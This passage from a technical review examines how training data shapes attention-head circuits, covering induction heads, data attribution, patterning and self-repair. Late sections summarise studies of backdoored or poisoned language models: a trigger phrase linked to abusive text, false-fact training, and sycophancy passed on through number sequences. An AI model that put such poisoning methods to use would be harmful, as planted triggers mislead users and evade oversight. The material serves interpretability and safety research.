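where *L*₅₀ and *L*₅₀₀ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 when induction heads formed. In the two extra normal runs by Şahin and colleagues, it peaked at 0.45 around step 1,600, or 3.4 billion tokens, and then settled at 0.42. Under HAPAX, it stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative.

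The HAPAX models appeared to make worse use of context the longer they trained, even while they were learning to do new tasks from examples. But the measure, which compares predictions at the 500th token with those at the 50th, gives a lot of credit for literal copying. The 500th token has far more text before it, so it is more likely to complete a pair that has already appeared. Avoiding repeats therefore hurts a model's predictions more at token 500 than at token 50.

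Şahin and colleagues recalculated the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither token. The jump disappeared from the normal model, and both models improved gradually. The first version of the paper described HAPAX as slightly better on this corrected measure, but the revised version reported no statistically significant difference. The jump mostly reflected the start of copying, although it had been used to link induction heads to in-context learning in general.

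### Whether models rely on induction heads

The HAPAX results are strong evidence against the idea that a model must form many strong induction heads before it can learn tasks from examples. In the two extra pairs of runs, accuracy with the answers excluded stayed below 3% until step 3,000 in both kinds of model and then rose at similar times. Function-vector heads also formed under HAPAX, and disabling them hurt performance on these tasks.

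The HAPAX models' success on these tasks doesn't show that induction heads are unimportant in a normally trained model. When Şahin and colleagues disabled just two previous-token heads in the normal model, its accuracy on these tasks fell almost to zero. In the HAPAX models, accuracy declined more gradually as the researchers disabled more of these heads. The two kinds of training seem to have produced different ways of doing the same tasks, so the normal model may rely on heads that the HAPAX models don't need.

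In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) ran roughly the reverse experiment. They mixed snippets of 20 random tokens, each repeated once, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Induction heads became more active, but the models didn't reliably get better at learning from examples. At 1 billion parameters, average scores on 14 standard benchmarks were 24.3 for the best mixture and 24.2 for natural text alone. Disabling the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer caused the largest relative drop in the models trained only on natural text, so greater activity in these heads didn't mean a model depended on them more.

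A weaker form of the stepping-stone conjecture could still be true, because HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it. The model kept L8H5 and about a third of normal copying accuracy, and a few induction heads might be enough to help function-vector heads form. Tracing each function-vector head back through the saved checkpoints would show whether it first did prefix matching.

The HAPAX training runs were also too short to rule out that a lack of induction heads limits how strong function-vector heads become later in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads in Pythia emerged at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until step 143,000, whereas training of the 1-billion-parameter HAPAX models stopped at step 19,900.

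## Removing or reweighting text chosen for its effect on induction heads

Şahin and colleagues chose which tokens HAPAX masks by reasoning about what induction heads do. Two other methods instead use measurements of the model to calculate which text to change. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, scored training sequences by how much each should strengthen one chosen head, then retrained the model without the highest-scoring sequences or with extra copies of them. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, chose a change to make inside the model, then solved for the change in the data that should produce it. Both methods produce a prediction before retraining, which retraining then tests.

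### Scoring text by its influence on one head

Mechanistic data attribution builds on influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let ε be the extra weight on an example *z*, *L*(*z*) the loss on that example, and θ the model's weights. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients from all the examples cancel out. Extra weight on *z* upsets this balance, and the model's weights move until the gradients cancel again:

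dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse makes the weights move less in directions where the loss rises steeply. For any quantity *f* that depends on the weights, the chain rule then gives the influence of *z* on *f*:

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

In most earlier work, *f* is the loss on a test example. Chen and colleagues replaced it with a measure of what one head does, and computed the gradients and the Hessian over that head's weights only. For an induction head, *f* is how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the token to be copied, averaged over random sequences that repeat. For a previous-token head, *f* is the average attention to the preceding token, and they used only the QK weights.

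Suppose a head has a single weight. If ∇*f* is 2, the curvature is 4 and the gradient of the example's loss is −1, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−1) = 0.5. The positive score means repeating this example should strengthen the head.

The formula omits indirect effects. A sequence that strengthens a previous-token head also helps the induction heads that read from it, but the scores for those induction heads don't include this. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but Chen and colleagues applied it early in training, when the heads were still forming. The scores are therefore rough estimates that need to be tested by retraining.

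### Retraining Pythia without the influential text

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. In each model, they chose a strong induction head and scored every training sequence from the period when the head formed.

| Model | Head | Steps scored | Sequences scored | Sequences repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | L3H3 | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 31M | L4H3 | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 |
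| 70M | L4H3 | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 160M | L5H10 | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 |

In the deletion runs, they left the highest-scoring sequences out of the weight updates. In the repetition runs, they inserted extra copies of these sequences at a step between 600 and 900. They describe the selected text as at most 10% of the total, although the repeated sequences for the 160M model come to 12%. For that model, they deleted only 80,000 sequences. In the control runs, they deleted or repeated the same number of randomly chosen sequences.

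Deletion delayed or weakened the induction heads at all four sizes, and repetition made them form sooner. The random controls had a negligible effect. Previous-token heads responded in the same way to deleting or repeating text chosen for its effect on them. Chen and colleagues checked that the induction heads' copying had changed, not only their attention. In the 14M model, they set the head's output to zero and measured how far the correct token's logit fell. This measure ranked the training runs in the same order as the prefix-matching score.

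Chen and colleagues tested whether any text with repeated phrases would work as well. They built a stricter control that matched the selected text for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, entropy and subject area. The text chosen by influence still had the strongest effect. It also had a stronger effect than text chosen using only the head's attention pattern, so the OV half of the head contributed useful information.

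Deletion didn't prevent the heads from forming, and the runs with deleted and repeated text eventually reached similar scores. Induction heads also kept developing when Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of the sequences in the window. On the 14M model, they also replaced the influential sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later in training. These replacements worked consistently better than random ones, so the heads don't depend on a special batch of text that arrives just before they form.

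The 95% result is less surprising than it sounds because random masking leaves the mix of text the same, so the remaining 5% still pushes the weights in roughly the same average direction. Deleting the top tenth changes the mix, but only partly. Copying could predict nearly a third of the tokens in HAPAX's training text, far more than a tenth of the sequences could contain. The deletions also applied only to the scored steps, so the heads' recovery doesn't show that they would form without any reward for copying.

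### What the influential text looks like

The top 10% of sequences account for up to half of the total positive influence. The highest-scoring sequences for the 14M model include mathematical text in LaTeX, program code, database rows, meaningless text that repeats "Aczg" over and over, and an XML file of colour settings in which long encoded strings recur almost unchanged.

Chen and colleagues also scored text for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The repetition in that text was often more abstract, such as a list of months with a number after each, or search phrases built on one template. They didn't retrain these models, so the causal evidence covers only models with up to 160 million parameters.

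To test whether the repeated structure matters more than the meaning, the researchers had a language model describe the patterns in the 14M model's top 2,000 sequences and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% across the four model sizes. Text based on patterns found with the 14M model raised the 160M model's score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for text based on patterns found with the 160M model itself.

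Much of the text that influences one induction head also influences the others. Chen and colleagues compared the 14M model's top three induction heads with three other heads, and found much more overlap in influential text among the induction heads than between the two groups. They then took the 100,000 best sequences for L3H3 and scored them for every other head. Most heads that weren't induction heads had scores about a tenth as large. In the retraining experiments, text chosen for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the others.

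The method therefore finds text that matters for copying in general, even though the formula contains only one head's weights, so deleting that text can't isolate the contribution of a single induction head. In the 160M model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger. In the 14M model, the changes stayed within about 0.1 and mostly had the same sign. A researcher who tracked only one head in the larger model could conclude that copying had been lost when it had moved to other heads.

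### From a desired change to a change in the data

Patterning relies on susceptibilities, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted from physics in *Structural Inference*. In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. Here the influence is a small change in the training data, and the response is a change in one part of the model.

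The calculation uses many slightly altered copies of a trained model. A copy with weights *w* gets a probability proportional to exp(−*nβL*(*w*)), where *L* is the loss on the training data, *n* is the number of examples and β is a chosen constant. An extra term keeps the copies close to the trained model. Researchers generate the copies by running gradient descent from the trained weights and adding random noise at each step.

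For a head *C*, let φ be the rise in loss when only that head's weights move away from their trained values. The average of φ over the copies, μ, measures how tightly the data constrains the head. Now suppose that one token in one context gets slightly more weight in the data, by an amount *h*. Copies that predict this token well become more probable, and μ may change. The susceptibility is the rate of that change:

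χ = (1/*nβ*) ∂μ/∂*h* = −Cov(φ, ℓ − *L*)

where ℓ is the loss on that token. The covariance on the right lets researchers estimate the effect from the existing copies, without retraining. If copies with a high φ also tend to predict the token badly, extra weight on the token makes those copies rarer. The average then falls, so χ is negative. After subtracting each head's average value, Baker and colleagues read a negative susceptibility as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive one as a sign that it works against the token.

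Putting one row for each head and one column for each token into a matrix χ gives, for small changes and up to a constant,

dμ = χ d*h*

where dμ lists the changes in the heads and d*h* the changes in the tokens' weights. Patterning solves this equation in the other direction:

d*h* = χ† dμ

Here χ† is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired dμ, or comes as close as possible. For example, if one head has susceptibilities of 3 and 4 to two tokens and the target is a rise of 5, the solution raises the tokens' weights by 0.6 and 0.8, because 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Changing only the first token's weight would also work, but would take a larger change of 1.67.

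For a whole circuit, it helps to split the matrix into pairs:

χ = Σ_k σ_k *u_k* *v_k*ᵀ

Each *u_k* is a pattern across heads, *v_k* is the matching pattern across tokens, and σ_k is the strength of the link between them. If the desired change is *u_k*, the equation reduces to d*h* = *v_k*/σ_k, so researchers only have to change the token weights in proportion to *v_k*.

Baker and colleagues had found a suitable pair in a model with 3 million parameters. The strongest pattern in its susceptibilities concerned where words begin and end. The second strongest separated the induction circuit from the remaining heads, and repeated token pairs from word endings. They counted a repeated pair only if its second token follows its first at most 5% of the time in general. The same separation of heads appeared in all four training runs they examined, although in the original model this pattern explains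 only about 2% of the variation.

### Weighting repeated patterns from zero to four times

Wang and Murfet retrained this model, which has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They weighted each token's loss according to the token's position along the second pattern. Tokens at the strongly repetitive end got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Tokens at the other end always got a weight of 1, and those in between got intermediate values. They trained four models with each setting.

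With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. Weights of 2 and 4 made induction heads form earlier and reach higher prefix-matching scores. Models with normal weighting typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads changed in a similar way, which suggests that in this model they formed largely because they were useful for copying.

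These results probably differ from the deletion results in Pythia because the two studies removed different amounts of the reward for copying. Chen and colleagues deleted a limited number of whole sequences during one period of training, while Wang and Murfet kept the weight of selected individual tokens across all the text at 0 throughout training.

The reweighting also had side effects. Models trained with a weight of 0 had the highest loss on ordinary text, and their heads responded differently to numbers, opening brackets, and the middles and ends of words. Wang and Murfet don't report a control that gives zero weight to the same number of random tokens, but random masking barely affected copying in the HAPAX experiments, so a general shortage of training signal is an unlikely explanation here.

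Calculating the susceptibilities for Wang and Murfet's experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once, so a comparison with a simple rule such as HAPAX's would be more informative. Their results show that the calculation can identify text that matters for the circuit, but not that it identifies better text than a person who already understands induction heads would choose.

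### Choosing between two bracket rules

Wang and Murfet then tried to control which of two rules a model learns. The models were small transformers that read up to 40 brackets and judged whether they were correctly nested. A model can do this by checking the nesting or, less reliably, by checking that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The sequence "())(" passes the counting rule but isn't correctly nested. They left all such sequences out of the training data, so both rules gave correct answers on all of it. They then used the omitted sequences as a test, on which a model that checks nesting scores near 100% and one that only counts brackets scores near 0%.

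To predict which rule a model will learn, Wang and Murfet used singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different weights produce the same behaviour. For a solution with loss *L*, the theory defines a free energy, which is approximately

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

Solutions with lower free energy are more probable. The local learning coefficient, λ, is larger when the data constrains the weights around a solution more tightly. If two rules have the same loss, the one with the lower λ is more probable. With 200,000 examples, the size of this training set, a λ lower by 0.5 makes a rule about 450 times as probable. Researchers can therefore favour one rule by adding data that raises λ for the other. This assumes that ordinary training finds the solutions that are more probable in the Bayesian calculation, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis.

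Here the susceptibility matrix has one row for each rule. If the two rows are uncorrelated and equally large, then under the patterning equation, each sequence's weight changes in proportion to the difference between its two susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 sequences in 30 trained models, then compared the three models with the highest test scores to the three with the lowest.

Two kinds of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and adding them should raise λ for the nesting rule. "Almost equal" sequences have two more brackets of one type than of the other, and the running count of closing brackets exceeds that of opening brackets for at least as much of the sequence as the reverse. Adding them should raise λ for the counting rule. Both rules reject both kinds, so the new data gives a model no direct evidence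 for one rule over the other. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of each kind, replaced other incorrect sequences in the training data with several copies of them, and trained 100 models on each dataset.

| Training data | Predicted change in λ | Measured change in λ | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 31.0% |
| More almost-nested sequences | Rise for nesting | Rise for nesting, almost none for counting | 0.4% |
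| More almost-equal sequences | Rise for counting | Fall for both, larger for nesting | 49.7% |

As predicted, all 100 models learned to count with the almost-nested sequences, and more models learned to check nesting with the almost-equal sequences. But in the almost-equal case, λ fell for both rules instead of rising for the counting rule. It fell further for nesting, which made nesting relatively more favourable. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for an equation that assumes very small changes.

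Wang and Murfet's choice of sequences may also have contributed. The strongest candidates for favouring the nesting rule included correctly nested sequences with no clear pattern, so they used incorrect sequences that were nearly as extreme and easier to describe. The added data was therefore partly their own simplification of the calculation's selection. They don't report a control with extra copies of random sequences, but duplication alone probably wouldn't give the two datasets opposite effects.

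The almost-equal result matters for corrupted training in general because the models behaved as predicted, but for a different reason. The test scores alone would have seemed to fully confirm the prediction. Wang and Murfet found the error only because they had also measured λ.

### A larger model and larger changes

Patterning has since worked on a larger model, but with a less direct link to the theory. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied it to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers to help developers train another model. The reward model tended to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. Reweighting its training data raised accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

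The reweighting was far too strong for the linear equation to predict the size of the resulting change. The researchers used the equation only to find the direction of the change, and set its strength by trial and error. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for these they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

It also had a large side effect. Accuracy fell by 44.1 percentage points on one set of questions where the model should favour answering over refusing. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. When they returned those pairs to normal weight and retrained, the fall shrank to 13.3 points. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The researchers measured the model's answers, not its attention heads, so the study doesn't show that patterning can control a circuit in a model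 of this size.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning in their retrained Pythia models. It improved when repeated text made induction heads form sooner, and got worse when deletion hindered their formation. They present this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. The HAPAX models seem to be evidence against this, because they learned tasks from examples despite having few strong induction heads.

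The two studies measured different abilities. Chen and colleagues compared the loss on the 500th token of Wikipedia text with the average loss on the first 50. Şahin and colleagues showed that a loss-based score of this kind mostly tracks copying. Deleting repetitive text makes a model worse at copying, so the score should fall whether or not the model can still learn a task from examples. When Olsson and colleagues introduced the score, they distinguished these two meanings of in-context learning and favoured the loss-based one, partly because it doesn't depend on which tasks a researcher picks.

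The results are therefore compatible. Chen and colleagues don't report results on tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt, and their models may be too small for a useful comparison, since even a normal model with 1 billion parameters gets most such questions wrong. A more practical check would be to recalculate their score using only tokens that copying can't predict, as Şahin and colleagues did with theirs. If deletion no longer lowered the score, the original drop came from copying.

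Even for copying, the evidence that the heads caused the change is incomplete. Deleting repetitive text can affect every part of a model, and the random controls show only that the choice of text matters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there could be a hidden common cause. To test for this, researchers could disable the induction heads in both the normal models and those trained with deletions. If the difference in scores disappeared, that would suggest it came mainly through those heads, while a remaining difference would suggest that the deleted text had also trained other parts of the model.

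## What a changed head shows about its role

Training on corrupted data can leave an important head unchanged or change a head that the model barely uses. To conclude that the model relies on a changed head, researchers have to check separately whether the model uses the head when it runs, whether training altered the head's weights, and whether the head behaves differently only because its input changed.

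Earlier experiments show that a change in a head, or the lack of one, does not by itself establish the head's role. The duplication data had no detectable effect on heads that GPT-2 small uses to spot repeated names. The Negative Name Mover Heads reversed after subject-duplication training, probably because their input changed rather than their weights. L9H1 dropped out of the year-comparison circuit, perhaps only because later layers stopped responding to it.

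A formula helps to separate changes in weights from changes in input. Let *h*(*w*, *x*) be the output of a head with weights *w* on input *x*, with primes for the values after training. The total change is

*h*(*w′*, *x′*) − *h*(*w*, *x*) = [*h*(*w′*, *x*) − *h*(*w*, *x*)] + [*h*(*w′*, *x′*) − *h*(*w′*, *x*)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new weights on the old input, and the second is the further effect of the new input. Cross-model output patching uses only the total, so it can't separate the two effects.

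The split also depends on which change is counted first. Suppose a head gives a name 0.6 of its attention and adds 3 to the name's logit per unit of attention, for a contribution of 1.8. After training, new input has cut the attention to 0.2 and new OV weights have cut the effect per unit of attention to 1, so the contribution is 0.2. Either change alone would reduce the contribution to 0.6, so whichever is counted first accounts for 1.2 of the total fall of 1.6. Researchers therefore need to swap weights in both directions, and shouldn't expect the two separate effects to add up to the total.

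Neither bracket measures use. For that, researchers have to compare the whole model's output with and without the head.

### What a sound test needs

| Requirement | What it guards against | Did the name-completion study have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A control trained on equally many altered but untargeted examples | Changes that any unexpected text would cause | Only in part |
| Several random seeds | Accidents of one training run | Apparently not |
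| Measurements outside the known circuit | Finding changes only where researchers looked | Yes, but with a metric that favours the circuit |
| Weight swaps between models | Mistaking a changed input for changed weights | No |

The clean model that Chhabra and colleagues trained controls for the templates and the amount of training. But the model gives random answers a much lower probability than correct ones, and improbable text produces larger gradients. A better control would end sentences with equally improbable words unrelated to copying names, such as a random noun after "The children went to the garden and picked some". If L9H9 also stopped copying names after that training, its failure wouldn't be specific to the name-moving data. Random masking served as a similar control in the HAPAX experiments.

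The duplication data happens to be close to such a control. Its null result suggests that an unexpected name in the middle of a sentence is not enough to disrupt the circuit, although an unexpected word at the end might be.

The published results appear to come from one training run for each dataset and number of epochs. This matters most for a head like L8H11, which began to contribute only after subject-duplication training. If the training sentences had been in a different order, another head in the same layer might have taken that role. Repeating the training with different orders would show whether L8H11 was especially suited to the role.

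Chhabra and colleagues patched every head between models, including those outside the circuit. But they measured the result by logit difference, which makes the circuit's heads stand out. As in edge attribution patching, the effect of a small change in a head's output depends on the size of the change and the gradient of the metric. Wang and colleagues had selected the circuit's heads because the logit difference in GPT-2 small is sensitive to them. If training changed the output of all 144 heads equally, patching would still show the largest effects in the circuit. To test for localised change, researchers should also compare how much each head's weights changed and measure how patching affects the probabilities of all tokens.

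The claim that most of the affected heads belong to the circuit also needs a baseline. Ten heads chosen at random from the 144 would include 1.8 of the circuit's 26 on average. Late heads tend to have more direct influence on the answer. In the last three layers, 13 of the 36 heads belong to the circuit, so ten chosen at random from those layers would include 3.6 on average. Chhabra and colleagues don't give a count to compare with either figure.

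### How self-repair distorts ablation scores

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a head by ablating it. Later parts of the model can compensate for the missing head, an effect called self-repair, and this can make the head look less important than it was.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. Many late heads showed self-repair, but on average it restored only part of the lost effect, and the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes replacing a helpful head's output even raised the correct token's logit.

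Part of this compensation happens without any other head or MLP responding. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor *S* that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor, *S′*, which magnifies everything that remains:

Δlogit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S′*) · ΔDE

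Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on it. With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rescaling alone offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average, though they treat this as a rough guide.

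Another part comes from later neurons that had been cancelling some of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and these neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Copy suppression by the negative heads works the same way.

Self-repair is a particular problem when researchers compare ablation scores before and after training. Suppose a head contributes 3 units both before and after training. If other components restore 2 of those units when the head is ablated before training, but only 0.5 after training, the head's ablation score rises from 1 to 2.5. The head looks two and a half times as important, although its contribution hasn't changed.

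Rescaling could also explain some of the growth in self-repair that Chhabra and colleagues found during clean training. The formula applies to logit differences too, and the model's rose from 3.56 before this training to 26.83 after 100 epochs. If the ratio stayed at 1.02, the amount that rescaling restores would rise from 0.07 to 0.54, so self-repair would grow without any new backup heads.

The opposite error is possible with the S-Inhibition Heads in the subject-duplication model. Disabling them had no significant effect, either because the model had stopped using them or because something else compensated. Rushing and Nanda's measure can't distinguish these cases, because it covers only direct effects on the logits, and these heads act mainly through other heads.

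Rushing and Nanda argue that imperfect self-repair is less harmful when researchers only need to decide whether a head belongs in a circuit, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. Studies of corrupted training depend on comparing the sizes of effects, so self-repair is a bigger problem for them. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding the rescaling factor fixed or using path patching.

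### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

It is also harder to infer a head's role from its place in a circuit if several circuits can produce the same behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that can complete names on their own, with every other connection set to zero. They call such a set a sheaf. They looked for a small set that preserves accuracy and whose removal breaks the task. After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for choosing the same connections.

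Two sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either sheaf. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every sheaf.

Chen and colleagues argue that backup heads can't fully explain this, because backups contribute little until researchers disable the main heads, whereas the alternative sheaves are all active in the normal model. But when they removed the first sheaf from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though at least 1,193 of the second sheaf's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are vital, or a set of connections that works when the rest of the model is disabled may fail when the rest is running.

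Chen and colleagues then reduced the 11 shared connections to three. With only those three, the model chose the right name 86.7% of the time. They run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. L10H7 is a Negative Name Mover Head, which in the full model lowers the logit of the right name.

The likely explanation is that L10H7 behaves differently in isolation. With no input to its queries or keys, it attends equally to every position. It should then suppress each name in proportion to how often it appears, lowering "John" twice and "Mary" once. Chen and colleagues don't discuss this, but adding two more mentions of "Mary" would test it, because the three connections should then favour "John". If this explanation is right, the three connections solve the task by counting names, and their accuracy in isolation is weak evidence of how the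 full model does it.

Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found no sheaf with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, but they did find accurate ones after separating sentences that name the indirect object first from those that name it second. They conclude that even this small core isn't essential. But separating the sentences makes the task easier, because a model can always copy the first name in one group and the second name in the other, without detecting any repetition.

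The criterion for success also affects how many circuits qualify. With another search method, repeated searches agreed on 35 of 644 connections when the circuit only had to choose the right name, and on 226 of 787 when it also had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Many different circuits can pass a test that compares only two names, which is another reason to measure more than the logit difference after corrupted training.

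Chen and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that many circuits should exist. There are more than 10^1,900 ways to choose 1,000 connections from 32,500, so if an answer depends roughly on the sum of the connections' contributions, many different sets must produce almost the same sum. The proof doesn't show that the model normally computes the answer in many independent ways.

Circuits that look different can also perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied sequence copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the task the same but varied how common its tokens were in the pretraining data. In each model, they ran three searches for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, extracting 75 circuits in total.

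The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found with one frequency band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared across most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected this in all six models they examined.

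They also found that the usual way of testing circuits can hide how incomplete the circuits are. It keeps all the outgoing connections of every selected component, which raised some circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Researchers who describe a circuit as a list of heads, as Chhabra and colleagues did for name completion, can run into this problem.

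The differences between the year-comparison circuits after clean and corrupted training could be ordinary variation between circuit searches. That explanation doesn't apply to the change in head L9H9 during the name-completion experiments, because Chhabra and colleagues measured that head's attention and output directly.

### Where other studies found changes

Other studies of altered or specialised training data partly support the claim that changes are localised, but they differ on where the important components are. Most measure which components the model uses instead of how the weights change.

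In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) trained GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) on text in which 3% of the passages linked a particular phrase to abusive language. They then scored how toxic the model's text was after that phrase. They mean-ablated individual MLPs in the trained model to measure how much it used them. In a separate test, they repeated the training with one MLP's weights frozen.

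| MLP | Toxicity score after ablation | Toxicity score after training with it frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Layer 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Layer 13 | Little change | 0.14 |
| Layer 16 | Little change | 0.12 |
| Layer 22 | Little change | 0.12 |

The ablations suggest that the learned behaviour depends mainly on early MLPs, but freezing a late MLP weakened the behaviour as much as freezing an early one. Training may normally spread small changes over many layers, or freezing any MLP may make the behaviour harder to learn. Repeated runs, and runs with the same number of weights frozen elsewhere, would help separate these explanations.

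A model can depend entirely on a component that training didn't need to change. Lamparth and Reuel found this in three-layer models with 338,000 parameters. Disabling any one MLP in the trained models removed the learned behaviour completely. Yet models trained with all their MLPs frozen still learned the behaviour, though it was 60% weaker and took 50% longer to train.

A study of false facts instead points to late layers. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 facts, varying how much of it was false. Some of the text, for example, gave Marseille as the capital of France. The models gave the false answer 27% to 33% of the time when half of the text was false, and more than 55% of the time when at least 90% was false.

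In the 3-billion-parameter model, the logit lens showed the preference for false answers mainly in layers 25 to 36, the last third of the network. When Churina and colleagues replaced the trained model's residual stream at the end of the prompt with its value from a clean model, this restored the right answer most often in layers 29 to 36. Disabling individual heads also had the largest effects in late layers, although some important heads in the 0.5-billion-parameter model were in early layers.

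The patching result is weaker evidence that training changed the late layers than it seems. The residual stream at layer 30 includes the output of every earlier layer, so replacing it also undoes any damage those layers did at that position. Patching at layer 5 leaves 31 altered layers to run afterwards, and their heads can still attend to altered information from earlier words. Late patches should therefore tend to work better even if training changed every layer equally. Churina and colleagues trained controls on true text, which changed general benchmark scores only modestly, but these controls don't show which weights changed.

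Two studies of larger models support the idea that training reuses existing heads. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose pretraining data contained phrases that made them switch from English to French or German. They ranked heads by how strongly each head carried the effect of these phrases, and separately by how strongly it carried the language of ordinary text. The two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, while random lists would almost never share that many.

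Disabling the shared heads also made German text much harder for the models to predict than disabling random heads did. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the large amount of French in the models' training data. Four to seven heads in each list were not shared.

Lasnier and colleagues worked within single models rather than comparing a clean model with an altered one. They point out that such a comparison doesn't separate the components behind one behaviour from everything else that training changed. Their approach avoids that problem, but it shows only which heads the models use, not which weights the altered data changed.

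*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared two related models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which has additional training on cybersecurity text. Both models judged whether computer scripts were malicious. L0H11 was an important early head in both, and the strongest later heads were in layer 12. Llama relied most on L12H28, while Foundation-Sec relied most on L12H15.

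Foundation-Sec's route was also more compact than Llama's. Patching the smallest version of each model's route changed the answer for 24 of 74 pairs of scripts in Foundation-Sec and 11 in Llama. Patching a wider group of heads in Llama changed the answer for 36. Fetterman concludes that Foundation-Sec inherited an existing route and that the cybersecurity training changed the importance of its heads. This resembles the clean training of GPT-2 small, which strengthened most of the original heads without changing their roles.

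The shared early head and layer are good evidence of inheritance. The change in the leading head is harder to attribute, because Foundation-Sec wasn't trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two models share a base model but had separate instruction training, which could also have changed the ranking of heads. The cybersecurity data wasn't deliberately corrupted, so the comparison tests whether specialised training reuses heads, not whether training on contradictory data does.

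Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, came closest to the ideal control. They trained one copy of GPT-2 to agree with users' false statements, then had it generate sequences of numbers. A second copy trained on these numbers also became much more likely to agree with false statements. Control models received the same quantity of numbers from the original GPT-2, so the two sets of text had the same form and apparent subject and differed only in their source.

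The weights changed in almost the same layer-by-layer pattern in both cases. By the standard measure of distance between weight matrices, each model moved about 40 to 45 from its starting point, and the two ended about 35 apart. Vir and Bhatnagar call this a small deviation from normal fine-tuning, but 35 is most of the distance that either model moved. If one model moved 40 and the other 45, the angle *θ* between their changes satisfies

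cos *θ* = (40² + 45² − 35²) / (2 × 40 × 45) ≈ 0.67

so *θ* is about 48 degrees. Changes at right angles would have left the models about 60 apart. The two kinds of training therefore had a lot in common, but a large part of the change differed.

A layer-by-layer map of weight changes would have missed this difference because it shows how far the weights moved but not their direction. In the name-completion experiments, researchers could take each head's weight changes after 3 epochs on random names and subtract its changes after 3 epochs of clean training. Both runs had 1,908 updates on the same templates. Finding the remaining changes concentrated in the original 26 heads across several seeds would be much stronger evidence of localised change than the patching results.
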